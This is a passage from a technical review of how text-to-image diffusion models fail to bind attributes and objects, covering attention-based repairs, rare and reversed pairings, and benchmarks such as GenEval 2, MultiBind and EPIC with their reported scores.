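Both gaps appear in Zhang and colleagues' crown and suitcase images, which were all made from the same starting noise. Attend-and-Excite was the method that turned the suitcase purple, and SynGen was one of the methods that left out the crown.

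Their own method, energy-based attention map alignment, combines the two aims. For each object *s* it minimises

L⁽ˢ⁾ = −(average similarity to the maps of its modifiers) + (average similarity to the maps of unrelated words) − λ · (peak of the map for *s*).

Similarity is the cosine between two maps, and λ sets the weight given to the strength of the object's map. If λ is too large, binding and image quality both suffer, so the two aims compete to some extent. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on prompts with two coloured objects. They captioned each image automatically and measured how similar the caption was to the prompt. Stable Diffusion scored 0.765, Attend-and-Excite and SynGen both scored 0.811, and the combined method scored 0.836. However, these scores are computed with CLIP, which is poor at telling which colour belongs to which object.

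*Predicated Diffusion* (Sueyoshi and Matsubara, 2023), which includes human ratings, translates a prompt into logical statements and treats attention values as degrees of truth. "There is a dog" becomes the loss −log(1 − Πᵢ (1 − A_dog[i])), which is small when at least one patch has a value near one. "The dog is purple" becomes −Σᵢ log(1 − A_dog[i] · (1 − A_purple[i])), which is large where "dog" is strong and "purple" is weak. Other terms express that purple things are dogs and that the dog is not yellow. With a slightly different logic, the statement that both objects in a prompt exist gives exactly the Attend-and-Excite loss.

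Evaluators rated images for 400 random prompts, each with two objects and two adjectives. All the methods ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same seeds:

| Method | Object missing | Object missing or merged | Attribute leakage | Faithful to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 64.8% | 73.5% | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| StructureDiffusion | 64.3% | 69.5% | 86.5% | 5.8% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 28.0% | 35.8% | 64.5% | 19.3% |
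| SynGen | 23.3% | 29.3% | 40.3% | 36.8% |
| Predicated Diffusion | 10.0% | 16.5% | 33.0% | 44.8% |

On average, then, the contrast is weaker than in the crown example. SynGen reduced omissions at least as much as Attend-and-Excite did, probably because pushing the word pairs apart leaves each pair some space of its own. Adding an explicit term for existence still cut the remaining omissions by more than half.

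Separating two objects' attention maps can also make images less faithful, because some prompts call for the objects to overlap. Sueyoshi and Matsubara tested prompts in which someone holds or wears an object, such as a man holding a bag. Attend-and-Excite reduced missing objects from 31.5% to 7.5%, but in about half the images the subject still wasn't holding or wearing the object, and the share of faithful images fell from 33.5% to 27.5%. A loss that made the two maps overlap raised that share to 52.0%.

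### Diffusion transformers

In the joint attention layers of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text vectors also change as the picture forms. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* that the diffusion transformers they examined concentrate attention on image corners and near the boundary between text and image tokens. A bright corner in a map from these layers may therefore be unrelated to any object.

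Bill, Simsar and Hofmann (2025), in *FOCUS*, applied the older approach to both models. Their loss makes the maps for one subject agree with each other and keeps the maps of different subjects apart, and they report consistent improvements. They also trained a version that needs no optimisation for each image, whose gains held on prompts outside its training set.

Image tokens far outnumber text tokens, so the text receives a small share of the attention in a shared softmax. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) proposes another repair, TACA, which multiplies the attention scores between text and image by a constant greater than one. It also adds a small amount of training to remove the artifacts this can cause.

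Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, looked in the text vectors for signs that an object would be omitted. They generated images with FLUX from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and recorded the key vector of each object's word in all 1,368 attention heads. They trained linear probes to predict from a key whether the object would appear in the final image. Probes on the early layers did little better than chance, while the best one in the middle layers reached 91.0%.

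To repair omissions, they subtract the average key for objects that were present from the average key for objects that were missing. During the early denoising steps, they add this difference to the keys of the object words in the 300 most informative heads. This makes the words look more "missing", but it helps the objects appear. Their explanation is that the signal normally leads later layers to draw what is absent, so strengthening it makes those layers respond more strongly.

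| FLUX.1-dev | Unmodified | TACA | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Four objects | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Six objects | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Colour score | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Shape score | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Texture score | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The first three rows give the share of prompts with every object present. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.81 for two objects means that each appears 90% of the time, and that six would all appear 53% of the time. Unmodified FLUX drew all six 18% of the time, so each added object makes the others harder to draw. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also improved, from 0.82 to 0.89 for two objects and from 0.24 to 0.35 for six. But neither repair changed FLUX's score for colour binding by more than two points. *TexTailor*, which adjusts the text guidance during generation, also lists confused colours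 and objects among its remaining failures on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Attend-and-Excite helps less on better models. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on SDXL, a 2023 model, using GenEval. It raised the score on two-object prompts from 81.1% to 83.6% and on attribute binding from 21.3% to 24.0%, while the time per image rose from 3.7 to 14.9 seconds. The paper's own method raised attribute binding from 39.0% to 48.3% on HunyuanDiT, a diffusion transformer. That method takes 68.5 seconds per image on SDXL and relies on outside models, using CLIP to help construct the starting noise and a vision-language model to list what is missing or wrong in the half-finished image.

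*CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate loss of this family. It fixes the presence and position of objects during roughly the first 30% of denoising, binds attributes to them until about 70%, and then stops intervening. It also weakens each term of the loss once the image satisfies it. The design is sensible because layout forms before detail, but there is no usable evidence yet that it works. The paper has full tables of results, including a rise from 0.325 to 0.453 in the average compositional score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but according to its text the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed". It also names only models of the older type with separate cross-attention.

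### Locating the fault

Attend-and-Excite, SynGen and their successors don't change the network's weights or the text vectors. When one of these methods corrects a failed image, the network was evidently already able to draw the combination. This suggests that the fault lay partly in routing, meaning that the information was available but did not reach the right patches.

One objection is that the optimisation may have added what was missing, perhaps by searching. Each gradient step moves the latent somewhere more favourable, much as trying another seed might. Stable Diffusion was faithful in 6% of the images that Sueyoshi and Matsubara collected, so if errors were independent, four attempts would include a faithful image about 22% of the time (1 − 0.94⁴). Attend-and-Excite, which takes about four times as long as ordinary sampling on SDXL, was faithful in 19.3%. This comparison favours resampling,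 because real errors cluster on difficult prompts and someone would have to pick out the good image. SynGen and Predicated Diffusion still do clearly better than 22%.

A search of this kind adds very little information when it corrects omission. Attend-and-Excite's loss uses only the peak attention of a few nouns, so the network has to supply a suitcase's appearance from its own weights and the text vectors. The repair by Baek and colleagues is stronger evidence because it involves no search. It adds the same vectors, computed from prompts with only two objects, to every object word in every prompt. These vectors cannot contain information about a particular sixth object, yet adding them more than doubled the rate at which FLUX drew all six. Routing is therefore at least part of the cause of omission in both old and new models.

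The case is weaker for leakage. Attend-and-Excite, which uses no information about pairing, lowered the share of attributes on wrong objects only from 68.6% to 63.8% in the count by Rassin and colleagues. SynGen lowered it to 23.8%, but its parser supplied the pairing, so the result cannot show whether the encoder had lost it. Probe and linear-map experiments on CLIP's vectors make a complete loss unlikely. The yellow kitchen example suggests that part of the problem is the information in the vectors rather than where the attention goes.

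Routing doesn't explain every failure. Even with Predicated Diffusion, which controls both presence and pairing, more than half of the images were unfaithful. Some of those failures may have occurred only because 25 steps of optimisation were too few or too weak. Others seem to come from what the network learned about the world. When Chefer and colleagues asked for "an elephant with a sombrero", strengthening both nouns tended to produce images more like paintings than photographs. They attribute this to the rarity of such combinations in the real images Stable Diffusion learned from.

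## Prompts that go against common pairings

Few photographs show an elephant in a sombrero. If rarity itself causes binding failures, these failures should occur mostly on prompts such as "a purple strawberry" or "a mouse chasing a cat", and better encoders and attention maps would only partly help.

### Whether failures concentrate on unusual pairings

In *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024) built a test from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and attributes. They took 100 pairs of objects, each object with one attribute, and switched the attributes within each pair, which gave 200 prompts in total. To score the generated images, they trained a classifier, EPViT, to judge whether the original or the switched prompt fits an image better, a choice that guessing would get right 50% of the time. EPViT chose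 correctly for 91% of the real photographs, compared with 63% for CLIP. It matched 59.1% of Stable Diffusion's images and 80.3% of SynGen's to the prompt that produced them.

Trusca and colleagues say that ordinary models draw the expected pairings well and the switched ones poorly. In their example, every model correctly drew "yellow grass and silver fence", but only models with the researchers' additions correctly drew "silver grass and yellow fence". They do not report accuracy separately for expected and switched prompts, and the average can't be used to check this claim, because a model that always drew the expected pairing would be right on half the prompts, the same as a model that assigned attributes at random. The switched prompts also don't use especially rare pairings, because the researchers chose objects that appear in Visual Genome several times with each of the two attributes.

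Trusca and colleagues measured leakage on a different set, the two-colour prompts of Feng and colleagues. Annotators judged whether any part of an object had the other object's colour. The leakage rate was 64.9% for Stable Diffusion and 32.1% for SynGen. It fell to 27.4% when the team also restricted each attribute's attention to its noun's region and encoded the phrases separately.

Rassin and colleagues came closer to isolating unusual pairings. They sorted prompts into those that override an object's typical attribute ("a purple strawberry"), those that name the typical attribute, and those whose objects have no typical attribute. But for each group they charted how raters' votes split between methods, which shows which method did best but not how often each kind of prompt failed. In one of their examples, "a blue and white dog sleeps in front of a black door", every method except SynGen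 drew a black and white dog. Rassin and colleagues attribute this to the usual colours of dogs, but the black could have come from the door.

Matched prompts give clearer evidence. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) matched 113 pairs of concepts that rarely appear together with common counterparts. A vision-language model scored the images from 0 to 1. All ten open models scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower on the rare pairs. FLUX.2-dev fell from 0.99 to 0.90 and Qwen-Image from 0.97 to 0.86. Failures therefore concentrate on rare combinations, though these models still draw most of those combinations correctly.

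### Reversed roles

In "a mouse chasing a cat", both animals and the action are common, and only the direction is unusual. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested ten actions of this kind, including a horse riding an astronaut and a baby feeding a woman. They scored every image with VQAScore, in which a vision-language model rates how well an image fits a text. Each image received one score for the familiar direction and one for the reversed direction:

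| Model | Direction in the prompt | Score for familiar direction | Score for reversed direction | Lead of familiar direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Familiar | 84.0 | 57.7 | 26.3 |
| SDXL | Reversed | 79.7 | 56.6 | 23.1 |
| DALL-E 3 | Familiar | 88.3 | 60.6 | 27.7 |
| DALL-E 3 | Reversed | 84.9 | 68.9 | 16.0 |

Reversing the prompt reduced the familiar direction's lead by only 3.2 points for SDXL, so word order had almost no effect on who did what to whom in its images. Word order had more effect on DALL-E 3, but the familiar direction still scored higher.

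Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because the models could draw "a mouse chasing a boy", which is also rare. Malakouti and Kovashka propose that a combination fails when its reverse is common. Pictures of cats chasing mice are common, but pictures of boys chasing mice are not. When they tested SDXL on substitutes of this kind, the requested direction scored 7.7 points higher than the reverse. The comparison is imperfect, since those prompts included detailed spatial descriptions and some of the substitutes, such as a boy chasing a cat, are not very rare. They also assumed the training data had this asymmetry rather than counting captions to check.

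### How a familiar pairing outweighs the prompt

Bayes' rule shows why a common reverse would matter. Let *A* be the requested kind of image, *B* its familiar competitor and *c* the prompt. Then

p(A | c) / p(B | c) = [p(c | A) / p(c | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)].

The first factor measures how strongly the prompt favours *A* over *B*. The second measures how common *A* is relative to *B* before accounting for the prompt.

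Suppose that in every million training images, one shows a mouse chasing a cat and 100 show a cat chasing a mouse. The prompt "a mouse chasing a cat" contains the right words for both scenes, so only word order favours the requested one. If the model treats the prompt as five times likelier for the requested scene than for the reverse, the odds of a correct image are 5 × 1/100, and about 5% of the images will be correct. Now suppose one image in a million shows a mouse chasing a boy and two show a boy chasing a mouse. With the same factor of five, the odds are 5 × 1/2, and about 71% will be correct. The requested scenes are equally rare. The results differ because the reverse of the first is 50 times as common as the reverse of the second.

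If the prompt were more informative, with a factor of 1,000 instead of five, the mouse would chase the cat in 91% of images. A strong association therefore prevails only when the model gets little information from the prompt about which pairing is intended.

Guidance should also help, because in the ideal case it raises the first factor to the power 1 + w. Trusca and colleagues used a typical setting, 1 + w = 7.5, which would turn a factor of 5 into about 175,000. For failures to be common at that setting, the factor must be close to 1. A factor of 1.2, for example, would rise only to 3.9, and about 4% of the images would show the mouse chasing the cat. Real samplers only approximate this calculation, but it fits how little word order affects SDXL's images.

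If this account is right, failed images should look like images of the more familiar pairing. *DCR* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026) tested this with video models. When asked for "a snowy beach with waves", the models produced a beach without snow, and when asked for a rainbow at night, they produced one in daylight. A language model then replaced the rare part of each prompt with its usual counterpart, such as "a tropical beach". Videos generated from these familiar prompts closely matched the failed ones.

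Their remedy uses the familiar prompt to identify the direction of the drift. Let Δ be the usual guidance term, and let *a* be the guided prediction for the familiar prompt minus the one for the requested prompt. The corrected term is

Δ* = Δ − λa, with λ = k · max(a · Δ, 0) / ‖a‖².

With k = 1, this removes all of the guidance that points towards the familiar scene. If none of it does, the guidance is unchanged. The correction starts after the first steps, to avoid disrupting the layout, and then grows stronger. Kang and Zwicker report improvements in all eight of their rare-prompt categories. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to images, trying to separate the prompt's direct effect from what it calls "Common Knowledge Bias".

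### Training on neighbouring combinations

Malakouti and Kovashka tried to weaken the association itself. Their method, ReBind, trains SDXL on combinations that share one role with the requested scene. For "a mouse chasing a cat", a language model proposes active substitutes, such as a mouse chasing a boy or some cheese, and passive ones, such as a boy chasing a cat. DALL-E 3 draws 20 images of each, and a filter discards images that fit the reversed description better. SDXL then trains on the remaining images for 1,000 steps, updating only a small add-on to its weights. The loss is

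L = λ · L_active + L_passive,

where both terms are the ordinary denoising loss and λ rises to 5, because the unusual active role is harder to learn. No training image is meant to show a mouse chasing a cat.

After training, the familiar direction's lead on reversed prompts fell from 23.1 points to 7.9. This was mostly because the familiar direction's score dropped from 79.7 to 65.8, while the requested direction's score rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. The training therefore made the wrong scene less likely without making the right one much more recognisable. The lead also shrank on familiar prompts, from 26.3 to 16.9. Reversing the prompt now changes the lead by 9.0 points, up from 3.2, so word order matters more and the default to the familiar direction is weaker.

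In a human evaluation, annotators compared each method's three highest-scoring images per prompt and chose the one that fitted the reversed prompt better. ReBind won 78% of comparisons with RRNet (an earlier method for drawing relations), 73% with DALL-E 3 and 69% with unmodified SDXL. The 78% is the paper's headline figure, but the SDXL comparison is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the training.

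Rewording did not achieve this. Malakouti and Kovashka had GPT-4o add positions and facial expressions to the prompts, which helped DALL-E 3 slightly and made SDXL worse. In terms of Bayes' rule, rewording can change only how strongly the prompt favours the right image. A longer description may not help a network that makes poor use of "chasing" and word order, and the association between cats and chasing mice stays in the weights. ReBind changes the weights, using examples in which the mouse has to be the chaser.

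Training directly on the requested scene also worked less well. When the researchers used DALL-E 3 images of both directions, the familiar direction still led by about 15 points. DALL-E 3 tends to draw a cat chasing a mouse for either prompt, so many images had the wrong caption. ReBind's advantage comes partly from choosing scenes DALL-E 3 can draw correctly, so the comparison doesn't show that substitutes are better than genuine pictures of the rare scene.

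The improvement was much smaller for actions the model wasn't trained on. A single model trained on six actions cut the lead from 19.5 points to 1.4 on scenes built from those actions, but only from 38.3 to 36.4 on feeding and kissing, which were not among the six.

### Borrowing from a familiar prompt

Changing the prompt during sampling can be enough to get a model to render an unusual attribute. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, prompted Stable Diffusion 3 for "flower-patterned" versions of various animals and found that accuracy fell as the animal became rarer in a large web dataset. Rare animals are harder to draw in any case, so this drop alone is weak evidence about pairings. But accuracy recovered when they used "flower-patterned bear" for the first few denoising steps and then switched to the requested animal.

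The full method automates the choice with a language model, which finds the rare pairing, such as "furry frog", and replaces the noun with one that suits the attribute, giving "furry dog". The sampler alternates between the two prompts for the first 10% to 80% of the steps, then uses only the original. The alternation lasts longer for attributes that need fine detail.

A two-dimensional example motivates the method, with one axis for the attribute and the other for the animal. Images of the furry frog should centre on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis. The model's distribution has the right centre, but its standard deviation on the attribute axis is 20 because the training data contained so few examples. Its distribution for the furry dog is precise and centres on (0, 10). Giving the frog's score a weight of 0.8 and the dog's 0.2 produces a distribution centred on (0, 2),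 with a standard deviation of about 2.2 on the attribute axis. The result is slightly dog-like but much more reliably furry. Its Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about 2.3, compared with 19 for the frog's score alone. However, the example assumes that rarity makes the model's distribution too wide, while the snowless beaches are consistent errors in one direction.

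*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) changes the text vectors without using a second prompt or a language model. Before each joint attention block, the method stretches the vectors by a factor of 1.3 along their main directions of variation, which moves the words' vectors further apart. It also rotates the remaining directions towards the difference between the prompt's vectors and those of an empty prompt.

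Both groups tested Stable Diffusion 3 on RareBench, a set of 320 unusual prompts by Park and colleagues. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of how well the images matched single-object prompts, out of 100:

| Unusual feature | Unmodified | Reworded prompt | Rare-to-frequent | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property ("a hairy frog") | 49.4 | 64.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| Shape ("a banana-shaped apple") | 76.3 | 65.6 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
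| Texture (a tiger-striped lizard) | 53.1 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 85.8 |
| Action ("a yawning crab") | 71.9 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
| Several features | 65.0 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 75.5 |

Rewording by GPT-4o was the best of the four for actions. It also raised the property score by 15 points, but still scored 25 points below the other two methods. It barely helped with textures and made shapes worse. Human ratings confirm the direction of the main gains but not their exact size. For properties, people rated the unmodified model 66.9 and the modified version 86.3 in the study by Park and colleagues, compared with 33.3 and 85.2 in the one by Kang and colleagues. Rare-to-frequent prompting made almost no difference on a benchmark of mostly ordinary prompts, where the colour score rose from 90.3 to 90.5.

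### Missing ability or unlikely result

A model that fails on a rare combination may be unable to represent it, or may be able to draw it but rarely do so under default sampling. The second failure is easier to correct, although it still comes from what the model learned.

For unusual attributes, the evidence favours the second explanation. Kang and colleagues changed no weights and applied the same stretching factor to every prompt, yet the property score rose by 40 points. As with the fixed linear map for CLIP's vectors, the improvement must come from abilities the network already had. Rare-to-frequent prompting is less direct evidence for this, because a language model supplies a suitable animal. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* reports that well-chosen starting noise also lets an unmodified model draw rare concepts, but the method uses a few reference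 images to choose the noise, and these could add information.

Reversed roles are a harder case. When Malakouti and Kovashka tested rare-to-frequent prompting with SDXL, the familiar direction's lead fell to 15.7 points, but the requested direction's score also fell, from 56.6 to 43.4. None of the other methods they tested made the requested direction score higher than the familiar one on average, and a horse riding an astronaut remained difficult even after ReBind's training. SDXL may therefore lack a usable representation of who is acting on whom, at least for some actions. But ReBind trained on only about a hundred generated images per action, which seems too few to teach the skill from nothing.

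### Results for newer models

Lei and colleagues tested four closed models as well, though not on the rare pairs. Their main benchmark changes a law of nature and, in one version, states the visible result, so the model only has to draw what the prompt describes. The score is set to zero if the model did badly on the ordinary version of the same scene, which widens the gap somewhat for weaker models. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the average scores were:

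| Model | Ordinary scene | Altered law, result stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 |

These scenes involve more than an unusual attribute, so the drop overstates how hard it is to generate a purple strawberry. But even the best models still do better when the prompt resembles their training data.

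Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of key objects and attributes with descriptions, to avoid words with strong associations. All ten open models improved, but by only 0.01 to 0.09. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, rising from 0.42 to 0.51 with a different judge. The associations are thus partly tied to particular words, but most of the difficulty remains without those words.

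## Current models given many requirements at once

The best current models rarely fail on prompts for two coloured objects, so researchers now test them with longer ones that also specify materials, numbers and positions.

### Why the original GenEval stopped being useful

GenEval scores images automatically. An object detector finds the objects, CLIP judges their colours, and the detector's bounding boxes give their positions. Kamath and colleagues compared these scores with the majority vote of three annotators per image. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the automatic and human scores were 2.4 points apart. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), the automatic score was 75.4% and the human score 93.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. With rewritten prompts, its scores rose to 82.1% and 96.7%.

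The detector learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and newer generators produce images that look less and less like those photographs. Kamath and colleagues call this growing mismatch benchmark drift. In one image, the detector labelled a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird, probably because birds in COCO tend to appear in the sky and toothbrushes in bathrooms.

Developers still publish the automatic score. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a technical report on a new image model, lists Google's Nano Banana Pro at 0.65 for attribute binding and the open model Qwen-Image at 0.77. Because of the drift, Nano Banana Pro's lower score is weak evidence that it is worse at binding.

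### GenEval 2

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts built from templates, with 100 prompts of each length from three to ten atoms. An atom is one checkable requirement, which can be an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Each prompt has at most three kinds of object. The templates combine words at random, which produces unusual scenes such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

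For half of the benchmark, annotators received a checklist of atoms for each image and ticked the ones it satisfied. A prompt counted as correct only if its image satisfied every atom. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, satisfying 85.3% of atoms but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

### Whole prompts compared with their atoms

The gap between 85.3% and 35.8% looks like a collapse, but multiplication accounts for most of it. If each atom succeeds independently 85.3% of the time, a prompt with *n* atoms succeeds with probability 0.853ⁿ, which is 62% for three atoms and 20% for ten. The average over all eight lengths is

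(1/8) Σₙ 0.853ⁿ ≈ 0.38, for *n* from 3 to 10,

or 38%, close to the observed 35.8%. Kamath and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their scores allow it for each model:

| Model | Atoms correct | Whole prompts correct | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 31.0% | 35.8% |
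| FLUX.1-dev, rewritten prompts | 80.4% | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Qwen-Image, rewritten prompts | 85.3% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, rewritten prompts | 84.4% | 32.3% | 35.8% |

The weaker models exceed the expected rate, probably because their successes cluster on the easier prompts. Qwen-Image and Gemini fall slightly below it. The standard error is a little over two points, so the largest shortfall, Gemini's 4.8 points without rewriting, is only about two standard errors.

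These averages hide a change with prompt length. Here are the results without rewriting, with the expected rates again calculated from each model's overall atom score:

| Atoms | Gemini, observed | Gemini, expected | Qwen-Image, observed | Qwen-Image, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| 4 | 58% | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 43% | 40% | 37% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% | 34% | 30% |
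| 7 | 18% | 31% | 10% | 25% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 12% | 22% | 4% | 17% |
| 10 | 4% | 18% | 2% | 14% |

With up to six atoms in a prompt, both models do about as well as expected if each atom succeeds or fails independently. With seven to ten atoms, Gemini satisfied 13.5% of prompts, compared with an expected 24%, and Qwen-Image satisfied 9%, compared with an expected 19%. Each observed figure in the table comes from about 50 images, so single rows are noisy, but the shortfall over the last four rows is too large to be chance.

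Differences in difficulty between atoms don't seem to explain the low share of fully correct images. For the ten-atom prompt "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin", multiplying Gemini's separate success rates for objects, attributes, counts and positions gives 18%, the same as the simpler estimate. Errors that tend to occur together would raise the share, so they don't explain it either. Either individual atoms fail more often in long prompts, or satisfying one makes another more likely to fail. The published atom scores average over all prompt lengths, so they don't show which explanation is right.

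Judging how well a model combines conditions requires knowing how often it satisfies each part alone, but all of these atom scores come from full prompts. Three-atom prompts are a rough substitute for separate parts, and Gemini and Qwen-Image each satisfied 58% of them. If the parts succeed independently, two should succeed together 0.58² ≈ 34% of the time, and three about 20%. On six-atom prompts, Gemini scored 36% and Qwen-Image 34%. On nine-atom prompts, they scored 12% and 4%. By this test, the best models of 2025 combined conditions about as well as expected at six atoms. At nine atoms, Qwen-Image fell far below the expected rate, while Gemini's shortfall could still be chance.

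### Which requirements fail

The human scores for each kind of atom, without rewriting, show that omission is no longer the main problem:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 30.4% | 22.3% | 11.7% | 17.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 55.6% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% | 60.2% | 71.1% |
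| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 86.7% |

Kamath and colleagues trace many of the attribute errors to misbinding in prompts that give different attributes to different objects. But binding now causes fewer failures than counting and positioning. At Gemini's rates, the three objects and three attributes in the motorcycle prompt would all be correct 74% of the time, while the two counts and two positions would all be correct only 24%.

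### Mixing up people

Binding is harder when a scene contains several people, because they all have faces, clothes and poses that a model could swap. In *MultiBind*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 508 photographs of two to four people. For each photograph, they made a background picture without the people and a reference picture of each person with the same face and clothes but a different pose and expression. A model receives these pictures with a description averaging 474 words and has to recreate the photograph. It must take each face and outfit from the right reference picture, and each pose and expression from the right part of the description.

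For each kind of attribute, the score compares every generated person *i* with every real person *j*:

Δ[i, j] = similarity(generated *i*, real *j*) − similarity(real *i*, real *j*).

The subtraction corrects for people who already looked alike in the photograph. A low Δ[i, i] means generated person *i* has lost their own features, and a high Δ[i, j] means they have picked up those of a different person *j*. Tian and colleagues set the thresholds for "low" and "high" to match human labels.

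In the results for faces, drift means that a face matches neither its own reference nor anyone else's, and a swap means that people exchange faces. Dominance means that everyone resembles the same person. Blending means that one face resembles two or more people.

| Model | Correct (of people) | Drift (of people) | Swap (of images) | Dominance (of images) | Blending (of images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
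| Nano Banana Pro | 84.0% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 82.3% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 24.4% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 58.6% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 14.5% | 53.7% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 38.7% | 45.6% | 11.6% | 3.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 43.7% | 20.1% | 17.1% | 11.7% | 31.5% |

Seedream usually kept the facial features from the references but often gave them to the wrong person as well. HunyuanImage blended fewer faces, mainly because it lost so many altogether. Clothing and general appearance were easier to get right. Nano Banana Pro did so for 95.4% of people, though Qwen-Image-Edit swapped them in 22.9% of images.

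Pose errors were different because they usually didn't involve giving one person another's pose. Nano Banana Pro got 68.0% of poses right, and only 1.2% of people had a pose that resembled someone else's. A low success rate is therefore not by itself evidence of misbinding.

Newer models still make these errors. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests how well models combine material from several reference pictures, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 88.8 out of 100, Nano Banana Pro 85.1 and FLUX.2, the best open model, 51.3. The closed models lost most of their points by copying the wrong details, combining the references imperfectly or making unrequested changes.

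### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest remedy is to have a language model expand the prompt before the image model receives it. For GenEval 2, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt in up to 110 words. One of the examples it followed turns "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave" into several sentences about the bus on the left, then several about the microwave on the right. This keeps each colour close to its object and gives each object its own place, so the language model handles some of the binding that the text encoder and attention layers would otherwise have to do.

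Rewriting the prompts raised the share that FLUX.1-dev satisfied in full from 15.3% to 29.5%, and the share for Qwen-Image from 26.8% to 35.8%. Gemini gained only 1.3 points. FLUX.1-dev's weights stayed the same, so about half of the prompts it satisfied after rewriting had failed before only because of their wording.

The choice of language model for rewriting prompts can matter a great deal. *GenOlympiad* (2026) is a much harder test that also covers physical consistency, hidden calculations and scenes that contradict ordinary facts. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 on the stricter of its two measures. Rewriting the prompts with PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialised model, made almost no difference, but rewriting them with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 33.0. On prompts like these, a strong language model can also work out what the picture should contain, so better binding is only one possible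 source of the gain.

### Generating, checking and editing

A remedy that takes more computation is to check the finished image and correct what is wrong. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that does this without additional training. Given "three red cups to the left of four blue bowls", a language model translates the prompt into a fixed list of requirements. The system then generates an image and checks each requirement separately, using an object detector for counts, the positions of the detected objects for "left of", and an image-text matching model for colours. It fixes a wrong colour by editing the image. If the cups are on the wrong side, it usually generates a new image, because the layout has to change. It stops when every requirement is met or after 32 calls to the image model.

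Mun and colleagues tested EPIC on GenEval 2 with FLUX.2 klein. They used the benchmark's automatic whole-prompt score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is more lenient than the human one:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One image | 34.2 |
| Best of 32 images, chosen by a vision-language model | 41.6 |
| EPIC | 71.5 |
| EPIC without rewritten prompts | 59.7 |
| EPIC without editing | 64.0 |
| EPIC without generating new images | 64.0 |
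| EPIC with random choices between editing and regenerating | 65.9 |

EPIC did far better than best-of-32 selection with fewer than half the images, averaging 13.6 image calls per prompt. Knowing which requirement failed apparently helps more than having many attempts to choose from, at least when the selector makes mistakes.

The benefit was much smaller on ordinary prompts. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, human raters compared EPIC's images with those from four other methods, including single images from the same generator, and found no significant difference in how well they matched the prompts. Many of these prompts may leave little to correct. EPIC's list of requirements was also complete for only 73.5% of DrawBench prompts, compared with 97.6% of GenEval 2 prompts.

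Editing can also break something that was already right. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, trained a planner, GenRevisit, that can return to any earlier image instead of always editing the latest one. Starting from the same unfinished attempts, choosing freely among earlier images gave a final score of 55.2, compared with 50.2 for always continuing from the latest. On the full benchmark, GenRevisit raised the score of Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image, from 29.0 to 84.3, with an average of 2.6 image calls per prompt.

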